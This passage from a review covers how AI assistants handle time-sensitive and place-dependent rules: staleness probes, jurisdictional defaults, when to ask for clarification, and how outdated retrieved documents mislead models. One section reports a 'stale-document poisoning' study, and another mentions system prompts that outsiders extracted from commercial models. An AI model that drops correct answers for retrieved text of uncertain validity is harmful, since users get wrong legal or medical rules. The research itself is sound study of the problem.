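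The probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was between 0.80 and 0.93 on the six models, against 0.49 to 0.56 for the existing methods. AUROC here is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers tested whether the probe detects changes that happened after training only by learning which kinds of fact change often. They compared it with the constant-rate formula above, applied to each fact's own record of changes before the cutoff. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, the formula scored 0.71, well ahead of the confidence-based methods, but the probe scored 0.91. So the probe uses information beyond the historical rate. That information might be signs that a term was ending, or a few early reports of a change if the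 real cutoff was later than the stated one. The study doesn't establish which.

In a simulation of the practical use, the system could check only 20% of its answers against the database. The methods for choosing which ones to check found these shares of the changed facts:

| Method | Changed facts found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Probe trained to detect wrong answers | 29% |
| Entropy of the answer's first word | 45% |
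| Constant-rate formula | 49% |
| Staleness probe | 63% |

These shares need careful interpretation because, on changed facts, all six models named someone with no record of holding the post more often than they named a former holder. Such invented names tend to have higher entropy than outdated ones, which probably explains why entropy does fairly well here. In a separate test that counted only errors where the model had named a real holder, the probe found 66% of the errors on average, and the best of nine other methods found 34%.

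The study's main limitation for this subject is that all four relations concern who holds a post or owns a company, and none resembles a tax threshold or a treatment guideline. In an extended set of 18 relations, the probe averaged 0.82 on a relation it had not seen in training, which is encouraging, but the researchers leave legislation and medical guidelines to future work. The probe was also weaker on obscure facts. It scored 0.95 on the quarter of facts that appeared most often alongside dates in a large public collection of web text, and 0.78 on the quarter that appeared least often, where local ordinances would probably fall.

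The models are also old and small, with at most 9 billion weights, so the result may not hold for current commercial ones. A company that rents a model through an online service usually can't see its hidden states, so only the developer could add a probe. The method doesn't need an exact cutoff, though. When the researchers assumed they knew it only to within a year either way, the average score on the extended set fell from 0.88 to 0.84.

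A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that their models don't use it when they answer, because removing a related pattern from the hidden states changed none of Llama 2's 300 test answers and fewer than 10% of those from two other models. However, this pattern overlaps very little with the one the probe reads, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the models use what the probe detects. For now, there is no good reason to expect that telling a model to mention when its answer might be outdated will make it use this information.

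### Requests that hide their dependence on time

All of these methods start from a factual question, but people often ask for a piece of work instead. Suppose that in December 2026 the owner of a Seattle café asks for an offer letter for a new barista at $21 an hour. The request doesn't mention the law or a date, but $21 is below the city's minimum wage for 2026 ($21.30), though it was above the minimum for 2025 ($20.76). A model that relies on the older figure will write an offer with an illegal wage. Similarly, a dosing plan requires arithmetic with a patient's weight and a number of hours, but it also requires a dose per kilogram from a drug label or guideline that may have changed.

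A detector can easily miss such requests. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) used a language model to find time-sensitive questions in existing tests. The model was told to count a question only if it had a verifiable answer that could change, and to exclude anything that depended on "personal/local context". That definition makes sense for cleaning up a test, but a detector that used it would miss the offer letter on both grounds.

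The search instructions for some commercial models go further. Amani and colleagues reproduce versions that outsiders extracted from OpenAI's models. The o4-mini instructions require a search whenever a task needs current knowledge "as an intermediate step", such as drawing the current president. The GPT-5.3-chat instructions require one for legal, medical and financial matters where a mistake could do serious harm, but exempt requests to rewrite, summarise or translate text the user has supplied. If the café owner pastes in last year's offer letter and asks for a tidier version, both the requirement and the exemption apply, and the instructions don't specify which takes precedence.

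Instructions only partly explain how often a model searches. GPT-5.3-chat ran a search on 140 of the 1,000 prompts under its own instructions and 169 under o4-mini's, while o4-mini ran a search on 634 under its own. In conversations that ChatGPT users donated, travel questions led to a search much more often than health questions. Many health questions surely need no search, but the pattern is a reason to test an assistant on medical requests separately.

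Some evidence suggests that models can notice when a reply depends on time, even if the user doesn't say so. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) had users return to a conversation after a long break without mentioning the date. Four models that reason before answering together consulted a clock in 157 of 168 replies, while a fifth did so in 1 of 42. Noticing that a wage has become illegal is harder than noticing that weeks have passed, because it also requires knowing which rule the task depends on.

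A system can deal with this by checking the facts behind the work instead of classifying the request. It can list the rules the document has to satisfy before drafting, then pick out every amount, deadline and named rule in the draft. The second check alone would miss the barista's wage, because the finished letter includes the $21 figure but no mention of a minimum wage. A deployer whose tool writes only a few kinds of document can prepare the list of rules in advance and have the system look up each one every time it drafts a document, however confident the model is.

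## Working out which jurisdiction applies

A model has to work out which jurisdiction applies before it looks up a rule, and models sometimes get this wrong. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a magazine report of accountants correcting AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual testing, uses a simple test: place matters if people in several regions could ask the same question and get different correct answers because local rules differ. Questions about tax thresholds, legal ages and prescription rules all meet this test. Software can apply this kind of test fairly well. For SituatedQA, Zhang and Choi trained a small classifier to recognise questions that depend on place, and it was right about 81% of the time, compared with 84% for people.

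### What a model can do when the user names no place

Suppose someone asks for the minimum wage without saying where. The model could ask where the job is. The user usually knows, so this is the most reliable way to find out, but it delays the answer and some people will give up. The model could instead infer the place from the conversation or the user's device. That takes no effort from the user, but they get no warning if the inference is wrong.

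If the model gives the minimum wage for one place and names the place, the user gets a figure at once and can correct a wrong assumption, but only if they notice the place name and realise that it matters. Comparing rates works well when there are few candidate places. "$21.30 in Seattle, $17.13 where no higher local rate applies" would answer the question for many people in Washington State, but few people would read a list of every US rate. The model could also explain how governments set minimum wages, which would suit a student writing an essay but not a barista checking a payslip.

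### An audit of jurisdictional defaults

A model's jurisdictional default is the jurisdiction it assumes when the user names none. Wang and Suresh measured this default with 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures". They removed all country names, statutes, agencies and local terms, and wrote each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese. They tested four models from US developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

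Each model answered every prompt three times: with no system prompt, with one that asked for direct and concise help, and with one that demanded a single best answer. That made 2,520 answers (60 × 7 × 2 × 3). A bilingual annotator, who couldn't see which model had written which answer, labelled each one by the country whose rules it mainly used. A second annotator relabelled 150 answers and agreed on 83% of them. Here are the averages over the seven models, as percentages of the answers in each row:

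| Prompt language and system prompt | US rules | Chinese rules | Another single place | Several places | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, none | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| Chinese, none | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| English, single answer demanded | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Chinese, single answer demanded | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

By default, the models compared several places for almost half of the English prompts. When told to give a single answer, they almost never did, and the share of answers that used US rules tripled. Chinese prompts got Chinese rules about half the time with or without that instruction. Asking for concise help left the shares close to the default (25.2% US rules for English, 45.2% Chinese rules for Chinese). So a deployer can probably ask for short answers safely, but telling a model to commit to one answer may remove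 the comparison that would have alerted a user in Canada or Ireland that US rules might not apply.

The language of the prompt mattered much more than the developer's country. When forced to give one answer, the Chinese-developed models used US rules for 81.1% of English prompts, compared with 69.6% for the US-developed models. The language effect went in the same direction for all seven models under all three conditions, though its size varied. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4 used US rules for 25% of English prompts and Gemini 3 Flash for 54%.

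Wang and Suresh suggest two possible causes, but their study can't test either. First, English web text comes disproportionately from the United States, and Chinese terms for institutions may appear mostly alongside mainland Chinese institutions, so the most likely continuation in each language would follow one country's rules. Second, the examples and ratings used in a model's later training may also come largely from people based in the US. Differences in the translated wording and hidden instructions that a provider adds for each region could also contribute.

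The percentages don't estimate how often real users get the wrong country's rules, because the prompts are bare noun phrases and people usually give more context. A general answer is also more reasonable for a prompt like "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" than for a question like "What's the minimum wage?" The audit covers only two languages, and it didn't measure whether users notice when an answer assumes the wrong country or are harmed by it. Its labels have no category for replies that ask the user for a country, so it can't show how often models asked.

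### Other languages and real questions

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested 32 models in 12 languages. They wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number, and collected the correct answers for 49 combinations of country and language or similar locales. Counting US answers would overstate the bias, because some are correct elsewhere too. A model that gives 21 as the legal drinking age when asked in Indonesian is right, since Indonesia has the same limit as the US. The researchers therefore calculated

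US bias = share of responses that include the US answer − share of local answers that happen to match it

For the 11 languages other than English, this came to 50% − 26%, or 24 percentage points.

That seems to contradict Wang and Suresh, who found almost no answers based on US rules alone when the prompt was in Chinese. Much of the difference probably comes from how responses were counted. Mor-Lan and colleagues counted every response that included the US answer, and the most common pattern (17.5% of responses) was a correct local answer with an unnecessary US one added. The US answer replaced the local one in only 6.5% of responses. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date for the US Constitution.

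Training models to follow instructions made the US bias worse in every family of models the researchers compared. The trained models listed more answers per question, and the extra answers were often American. A comparison of several places can therefore still be biased, because the model has to choose which places to include.

Within a language, the models favoured larger countries. Spanish questions drew too many answers that fit Spain, Mexico or Argentina and too few that fit Honduras or Bolivia. English questions drew too few that fit Australia, New Zealand or South Africa. A country's share of the answers rose roughly with the logarithm of its population, which explained 41% of the variation.

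In 2021, Zhang and Choi took questions that named a place, deleted the name, and had annotators supply the answers for other places. Without a place in the question, their retrieval system answered 23.8% of the US cases correctly, 10% of the Indian ones and 2.9% of those from rarely mentioned places. The US and Indian samples were small (42 and 20 cases). Restoring the place raised the system's overall accuracy on these questions from 6% to 25%, and further training on such questions added less than two points.

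All these researchers wrote or edited their questions to leave out the place. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used real English queries from chatbot users and found that about 9% of responses defaulted to US rules, institutions or norms without any sign that the user was American. The rate may be lower than in the audit because many real queries, such as one about foods high in protein, have the same answer everywhere. It rose from 9.1% without web search to 13.1% with it, although one of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, improved with search.

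### How signals of place mislead

The best evidence of which jurisdiction applies is a place the user names for the case at hand, as in "my job is in Tacoma". A home address is weaker evidence because different rules depend on different facts. A minimum wage depends on where the job is, a dispute over a house may depend on where the house is, and a contract may name the law that governs it. An assistant should therefore ask for the fact that the rule depends on, such as where the job is rather than where the user is.

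A device's location is usually enough for a shopkeeper asking about opening hours, but it points to the wrong jurisdiction for a traveller with a question about a tax return at home, or for a woman in London arranging care for her father in Delhi. A location estimated from the internet connection is even less reliable, because a company network or a VPN (a service that routes traffic through another location) can put the user in the wrong country.

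The wording of a question can also suggest the jurisdiction. "HMRC" points to the United Kingdom and "the IRS" to the United States, though an American living in London may have to deal with both. "Medicare" covers mainly older people in the US and nearly everyone in Australia. Prices in dollars fit the US, Canada, Australia and several other countries, and more than twenty countries use the euro. The spelling "labour" makes the US less likely but doesn't distinguish Britain from India or New Zealand.

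A user's language is a poor guide to jurisdiction for the people who most need help with unfamiliar rules. Wang and Suresh note that immigrants and international students often write in the language they find most comfortable, which may not be the language of the country whose rules apply. By their figures, a Chinese speaker in Seattle who asked about unemployment insurance in Chinese would get China's rules about half the time and US rules alone about 1% of the time. Even when people haven't migrated, their language rarely identifies a single country. French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries, according to Mor-Lan and colleagues.

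Several signals can also agree and still be wrong when they have the same cause. Someone who moved from Mumbai to Seattle last year may use Indian spelling, mention rupees and have an Indian phone number. All three reflect where the person used to live, and a system that treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident that the person still lives in India.

### What location costs in privacy

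A precise location can reveal where someone lives, which clinic they visit or that they are seeing a lawyer. Most questions about rules can be answered with a much less precise location. The country is enough for many national taxes, but some questions need a city. *Place Matters* (2025), a study of models' legal answers, named cities because local ordinances can decide a planning or traffic case. A system can request the largest area that is enough to answer the question and discard the location afterwards.

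If a system remembers where a user lives, the user doesn't have to repeat it, but the system then holds personal information that can go out of date when they move. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a memory feature for Claude that is on by default for individual plans. Users can edit or delete what it stores, and it leaves out topics such as health and beliefs unless they choose to include them. Someone who has just moved to another country may not think to check what is stored before asking about tax.

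Inferring where a user lives intrudes on their privacy even if the system stores nothing. Guessing a person's country from their language and spelling comes close to guessing their nationality, and Ceron and colleagues warn about profiling users from limited cues. If the system asks directly, users decide what to reveal, and they can ask about a place without saying that they live there.

### When to ask and when to assume

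The idea of treating clarification as a decision under uncertainty is older than language models. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) traces it to work by Paek and Horvitz in 2000. In its simplest form, the system should ask when

chance of the wrong place × cost of a wrong answer > cost of asking

Suppose a worker wants to check a payslip, and their phone's location is Seattle, but there is a 10% chance that their job is somewhere else. If a wrong answer would cost the worker $50 in lost pay and wasted time, the expected cost of guessing is 0.1 × $50 = $5. Answering a question would cost them only $1 worth of time and patience, so the system should ask where they work. With these costs, it should guess only if the chance that the job is elsewhere is below 2%.

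The system can also answer for Seattle and say so. Call the cost of reading the extra sentence s, the chance of the wrong place p, and the cost of a wrong answer L. If the place is wrong, the user notices with probability d and spends r on correcting it. Then

expected cost of a stated assumption = s + p × (d × r + (1 − d) × L)

With s at 10 cents, d at 90% and r at $1, the payslip answer has an expected cost of 0.10 + 0.1 × (0.90 + 5), or $0.69. That beats both the silent guess and the question. Here are some other cases, with every figure chosen for illustration:

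| Question | Chance of wrong place | Cost of wrong answer | Silent guess | Stated assumption | Asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage, out of curiosity | 10% | $1 | $0.10 | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Wage, to check a payslip | 10% | $50 | $5.00 | $0.69 | $1.00 |
| Wage, to check a payslip, no clue to the place | 60% | $50 | $30.00 | $3.64 | $1.00 |
| Deadline for an appeal | 10% | $500 | $50.00 | $5.19 | $1.00 |

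Stating an assumption works best when the guess is probably right and a mistake would do little harm. For a legal deadline, asking is much better. The result depends heavily on how many users notice when the model assumes the wrong place. In the payslip case, stating the assumption beats asking only if at least 84% of them notice, and Wang and Suresh leave the question of whether such statements work to future studies. Recent migrants may notice less often than other users because they may not know that the rule differs between the two places. The calculation also assumes that users can answer the question correctly, but someone who works in three cities may be unable to.

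A clarifying question is worth asking only if the reply could change the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea in a system that estimates how much a reply would improve the outcome and subtracts a penalty for asking. Other methods choose the question that removes the most uncertainty, even if the reply wouldn't change the answer. For example, asking an Idaho worker which city the job is in would remove a lot of uncertainty, but it wouldn't change the minimum wage, because Idaho's cities can't set a higher one. In Washington, the reply can change the applicable minimum wage by more than four dollars an hour.

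On longer tasks, a model should ask which jurisdiction applies before it begins, because if it drafts an employment contract for the wrong state, it may have to start again. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent can keep working while it waits for a reply. For example, it could draft the parts of the contract that are the same everywhere.

Models tend to ask too rarely. *When to Ask, When to Answer* cites earlier findings that they check their understanding less often than people do. Part of the reason may be that developers often train them on ratings of single replies, and a rating of this kind gives a question no credit for the better answer that comes later. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) tries to correct this by giving each question its own reward:

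reward = log p(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log p(correct answer, without it)

If a reply naming the country raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 80%, the reward is log 8, or about 2.1. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the reward is zero. The method adds a separate reward for asking at the right time.

### Looking up the location before asking

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 a system prompt that favoured acting over asking. According to the new section, which Willison reproduced, "the person typically wants Claude to make a reasonable attempt now" when a request leaves out minor details. Under these instructions, Claude should ask first only if it can't answer the request without the missing information. If a tool could supply that information, for example by looking up the person's location, Claude should use the tool before asking.

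Looking up a user's location makes sense for questions about tomorrow's weather or a nearby pharmacy, because people don't want to name their city first and the lookup is usually right. But for questions about rules, the country usually matters, and the model can answer without knowing it. It can't answer a question about a missing attachment, but it can always give some country's minimum wage. A lookup also finds the device, which may not be where the user works. Someone who works in Portland, Oregon, but asks from home across the river in Vancouver, Washington, would get Washington's rate, in an answer that looks tailored to them.

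The costs in the table also suggest that a lookup is worth less than it seems. Suppose someone is checking a payslip, and a lookup cuts the chance that the model assumes the wrong place from 60% to 10%. This saves $25 if the model would otherwise guess silently, but 31 cents ($1.00 minus $0.69) if it would otherwise ask, which may not justify the loss of privacy. For the appeal deadline, a lookup saves nothing because asking is cheapest with or without it. A lookup can still make the question easier to answer, because the model can ask "Is the job in Seattle?", which needs only a yes or no.

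Anthropic later dropped the section but kept much of the approach. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an Indonesian edition of Anthropic's system prompts page, gives the version of 9 November. In that version, if someone refers to "my location", Claude should search for a tool that can find it instead of asking. Claude should also try to address even an ambiguous query before seeking clarification.

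The same version makes an exception for children's medicines. If a parent gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude asks for both, and it doesn't give a dose from memory. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the same rule. The stated reason is that a small error can seriously harm an infant, and the formula favours asking in such cases. A deployer could write a similar exception for appeal deadlines, dismissals and tax filings. If the user hasn't said which jurisdiction the case falls under, the model would ask before giving a date or figure, even if a lookup has located the user's device.

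## Finding the current rule and checking that a source still applies

Once a system has identified the date and jurisdiction a question concerns, it can look for the rule. An error at any step can lead it to an outdated rule. The model may not search, or may search for the wrong year. The search engine may rank an old page first, and the model may repeat that page's rule without detecting that the rule is no longer in force.

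### Deciding to search

Some models are more likely to search when a question mentions time. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about news too recent for them to have learned, and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used search on at least 90% of the news questions and on only 2 of the general ones.

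The researchers scored each model on news questions. The score was the share of questions for which the model searched and answered correctly, minus the share for which it didn't search (excluding a few that it answered correctly by reasoning). Both models scored about 0.84 on questions with a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", and just under 0.6 on the rest. The study is small, covers cheaper models and ran each question once. The gap is still relevant here because most questions about rules, such as "What's the minimum wage in Seattle?", contain no time cue.

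Mistral Small failed differently. It didn't search for 152 of 191 news questions, and for 90 of those it chose the option "not enough information to answer". When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. So a model can detect that it lacks information and still not search for it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) cites a study in which four other models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that needed a search, which still left at least 6% to stored knowledge.

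### Wording the query

A good query includes the date and place, even if the user's question didn't. In the conversations Amani and colleagues studied, chatbots' queries became more precise about time and place with each round of searching, partly because the models picked up terms from earlier results. A model could also pick up a wrong detail this way. If the first round returns pages about Washington State, the model may next search for the state's rate instead of Seattle's.

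Models may also add the wrong year to a search. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) found that the queries of legal research agents tended to reflect the time of their training cutoff. In December 2026, a model with this habit might search for "Seattle minimum wage 2025" and find a page that matches the query but gives the previous year's wage. The researchers then trained an agent with reinforcement learning, rewarding good results but giving no direct feedback on its queries. In one set of tests, this agent wrote 502 queries with an explicit time reference, while other agents built on the same model wrote between 97 and 227.

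A deployer who can't retrain the model can have ordinary software put the date and place into the first query. If the question is about a past event, the date should be the date of that event. Adding the date may not be enough to find old law, however. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) found that web search tends to return the current version of a statute even when the question concerns an earlier one.

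### Old copies and unreliable dates

A search engine answers queries from an index that it built from copies of pages it collected earlier. If a page has changed since then, the engine may still rank the old text and show a snippet of it. A company's own document store can be even more out of date, because it contains whatever someone last loaded into it.

Opening the page usually solves the first problem, but models often skip this step. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) analysed more than 7,000 failed attempts by search agents. In 20% of them, the agent relied on snippets without opening the authoritative site. In another 15% it read only part of the right page, often the first few items of a list, and in 10% it preferred blogs to official government portals. A blog that copied a government table may still show the old figures after the government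 updates it.

Many web pages have no date, and the dates on others can be misleading. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that most updates to web pages are minor edits. Correcting a typo can reset a page's "last updated" date even though the rule on it is obsolete.

A page can also be newer than its date suggests. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before a chosen date, using about 390 forecasting questions (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*). Roughly a third of the pages from each engine contained information from after that date. One was a missile database that first appeared in 2017 and included launches through 2023. Another gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A date filter is therefore a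 poor way to find the rule that applied in an earlier year, because it can return a page where a newer rule has replaced the old one.

A model can find an accurate date and still be wrong about what happened on it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that chatbots confused the date of an event with the date of the article about it, and the date of a decree with the date of the vote before it. A new rule can likewise have separate dates for its adoption, publication and entry into force.

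### Ranking the results

Many document stores search by meaning. They convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This works badly for successive versions of a rule. If an amendment changes a deadline from 30 days to 60, the two versions are almost equally close to a question about the deadline, as *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out.

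Preferring newer documents helps, but at a cost. To measure it, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, compared monthly copies of Wikipedia and found sentences in which a fact had changed. A language model turned these into 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. The researchers also built a search engine that held both the old and the new versions of the articles. They ran it once on text matching alone and once with a formula that lowered a document's score as it aged:

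| Ranking method | Current document in top five | Outdated document in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Text match only | 87% | 88% |
| Text match with a preference for newer documents | 70% | 50% |

The preference kept outdated documents out of many top-five lists, but half the lists still contained one, and fewer contained the current document. Presumably newer pages on other subjects ranked above it. The same could easily happen to sources for rules that rarely change. Idaho's minimum wage has been $7.25 for years, so a good source for it may be old.

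Some systems use a language model to re-rank the results, and these models have their own bias toward newer dates. Fang and colleagues had seven models rank 100 passages for each query, then put an invented publication date on every passage, with the newest dates at the bottom of the list, and had the models rank them again. All seven moved passages with newer dates up. The average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, and one passage moved 95 places. Larger models were less affected. The study used models from 2024 and earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

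An outdated passage that reaches the model harms its answers much more than an irrelevant one does. Ouyang and colleagues scored answers by subtracting the percentage that were false or misleading from the percentage that were correct. Llama-3.1-70B scored 88.0 when it received one current passage and six irrelevant ones, but 63.9 when an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones. Every passage included the date of its last change, and the prompt included an instruction to prioritize the most current information.

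The order of the passages mattered too. Given one current and one outdated passage, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.9 when the current one came first and 61.0 when it came last. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B did far better with the current passage last, scoring 61.5 compared with 7.8 when it came first. These are also 2024 models, but the result suggests that deployers should test both orders with their own model.

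### When an outdated document overrides a correct answer

A single outdated document can make a model give up a correct answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 rules and recommendations that had been reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a four-decade-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies. For each reversal, the researchers used official sources to write two matching documents, one supporting the old answer and one supporting the current answer.

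The first of their two measures is the poisoning rate. It counts only questions that the model answers correctly without any document:

poisoning rate = correct answers that an outdated document makes wrong ÷ all answers that were correct without a document

This leaves out errors that the model would have made anyway. On the medical questions, the researchers varied two parts of the prompt. They introduced the document either neutrally or as the "most current" documentation, and they either did or didn't tell the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. The poisoning rates were:

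| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral introduction | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current" | 34% | 61% |
| Neutral introduction, told to follow the document | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current", told to follow the document | 66% | 76% |

Deployers have good reason to tell a model to follow its documents, because this discourages invented answers. But when a document was out of date, that instruction roughly doubled the poisoning rate for both models, as the table shows.

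With the instruction in place, the rates for four open models across the four fields ranged from 17% to 91% (for Llama-3.1-70B on medical questions). Rates were lowest in software and highest in medicine, and larger models were no safer overall. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, probably under the same instruction. It abandoned a much smaller share in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), although those samples are small.

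When six open models received the current medical documents, none of their correct answers became wrong, and the documents corrected 97% to 100% of their errors. But the models also followed many outdated documents, so whether a rule still applied had too little effect on whether they followed it.

The documents in this study were very short, often just a year and a recommendation. A real guideline might open with a notice that a newer edition has replaced it, which would give a model more information. A copied paragraph or a search snippet would give it about as little as these documents did.

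### The same document on two dates

A current and an outdated document differ in content as well as validity, so the comparison above can't isolate the effect of time. Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old rule had ended. They gave each model the old document twice, with the same question and answer options. They changed only the date of the question, which was before the rule ended in one version and after it ended in the other.

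The second measure, the applicability gap, captures how much the model's answers changed:

applicability gap = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it has been superseded

A model that always follows the document has a gap of 0, because it gives the old answer both times. A model that switches on every question has a gap of 1. The researchers supplied either the dates alone or the dates with a statement of when the old rule stopped applying, which they put in a sentence or a small table:

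| Model | Dates only | End stated in a sentence | End stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Qwen2.5-72B switched its answer on 6 of the 50 questions with dates alone, and on all 50 once the prompt stated when the rule had ended.

When the prompt gives only the dates of the document and the question, such as 2019 and 2026, the model has to remember from its training that a reversal happened in between and apply it. When the prompt gives an end date, the model only has to compare two dates. The larger models did this almost perfectly, but the smaller ones still failed on most questions. Ordinary software never gets this comparison wrong, so a system that has the end date can remove the expired document before any model reads it.

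Experiments on the internals of the two larger models suggest that they actually make this comparison. Ahmed and colleagues copied the model's internal representation of the question's date from the version in which the rule was still valid into the version in which it had ended. This almost completely restored the model's preference for the old answer. Doing the same with the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also helped with comparisons unrelated to time, such as whether a number exceeded a threshold. The researchers used at most 20 questions per model, chosen because the model already behaved as expected on them.

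Asking a model whether a document is outdated is less reliable. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. It also gave up 35 of 53 correct answers when a separate prompt told it to follow the document, although it had labelled all 53 of those documents superseded. A system that uses a model to judge its documents should therefore withhold the rejected ones instead of adding a warning.

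### Why the newest page can be the wrong one

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to keep outdated documents away from the model by re-ranking the search results. Their re-ranker scored each document like this:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing an earlier rule

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the store to 1 for the newest. The store held one current and two outdated documents for each question. When the dates were accurate, the re-ranker lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law, but the rates were still between 53% and 61%. Without dates, three of the four results improved by 1 to 4 points and one got slightly worse. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document, so it did worse than a system that ignored dates.

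This formula can also go wrong when every date is right. Suppose a store holds Seattle's announcements of its minimum wage for 2025, 2026 and 2027, each published in the autumn before the rate took effect. Their recency values are 0, 0.5 and 1. If each has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and none gets the small bonus, they score 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90. In early December 2026, the system would choose $22.14, the rate for 2027. The correct announcement, for 2026, could win only if its similarity were more than 0.5 higher than that of the 2027 one, which won't happen when the announcements are nearly identical apart from the numbers.

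Drafts cause the same problem. A bill or consultation paper is newer than the law it would change, but the change may never become law. Commentary can mislead because its date is when the article was published, while the rule it discusses may be years old, only proposed, or from another country. In search results, a law firm's post from this week can easily rank above the statute it explains.

Newer studies show that such pages confuse models that can search. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models on 144 questions about facts that change often. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% correctly. They found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro erred mainly because conflicting pages led them to wrong answers even after they had found the information they needed.

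They also found a weakness in earlier tests, including HoH. Nearly all the misleading documents in those tests were older than the correct one, so a model could do well simply by choosing the newest. Hu and colleagues therefore built a test in which this shortcut fails. They added recent pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world. They also put new dates on old text, as happens when a website republishes an old story, and invented some false documents. Here is how GPT-5.4-mini did:

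| Documents given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only documents that support the right answer | 70.8% |
| With outdated pages added | 64.6% |
| With outdated pages and pages on a different question | 55.6% |
| With republished and invented text as well | 43.1% |
| The same documents, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages alone lowered the model's score by about 6 points. Adding pages that were current but answered a different question increased the drop to 15 points. For rules, these would include pages giving another city's current wage. The last two rows are less typical of ordinary searches because they include deliberate falsehoods, but they show that web addresses influenced which claims the model accepted. Dates did too. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages, without changing the text, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points.

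Having a model judge each document before answering helped some models. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on the fourth set from 43.1% to 57.6%, and Qwen3.8-27B improved by a similar amount. But GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 34.8% to 19.8%, so a deployer should test this step before relying on it.

### When a document contradicts stored knowledge

If a retrieved document contradicts what the model learned in training, either could be out of date. Models in the poisoning study trusted documents too much, but models can also trust them too little. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* attributes 8.2% of the chatbots' errors to the model substituting its own reasoning for the evidence it had retrieved. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 21.2%. Even so, turning search off lowered accuracy on questions about the US and Canada by 31 to 46 percentage points.

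A fixed rule for whether to trust the model or the document will therefore fail in some cases, but a disagreement between them is useful. In every case that Ahmed and colleagues counted as poisoning, the model had given the current answer on its own and the document supported an older one. A system that first answers without documents and then compares the two would have detected a conflict each time. It would also detect one when the document is right and the model's own answer is out of date. Either way, the next step is to find out when each rule took effect and whether something has replaced it. This procedure requires an extra call to the model, and nobody has tested it on the 317 reversals.

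A citation doesn't show that the model resolved the conflict properly. *Retrieved but Not Read* cites an experiment on one open model in which up to 57% of citations were rationalisations, meaning that the model attached a source to an answer it already had. Amani and colleagues found that at least 15% to 20% of the claims in chatbots' answers had no support in any page the search returned, and that these claims were the least accurate.

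### What a document store should record

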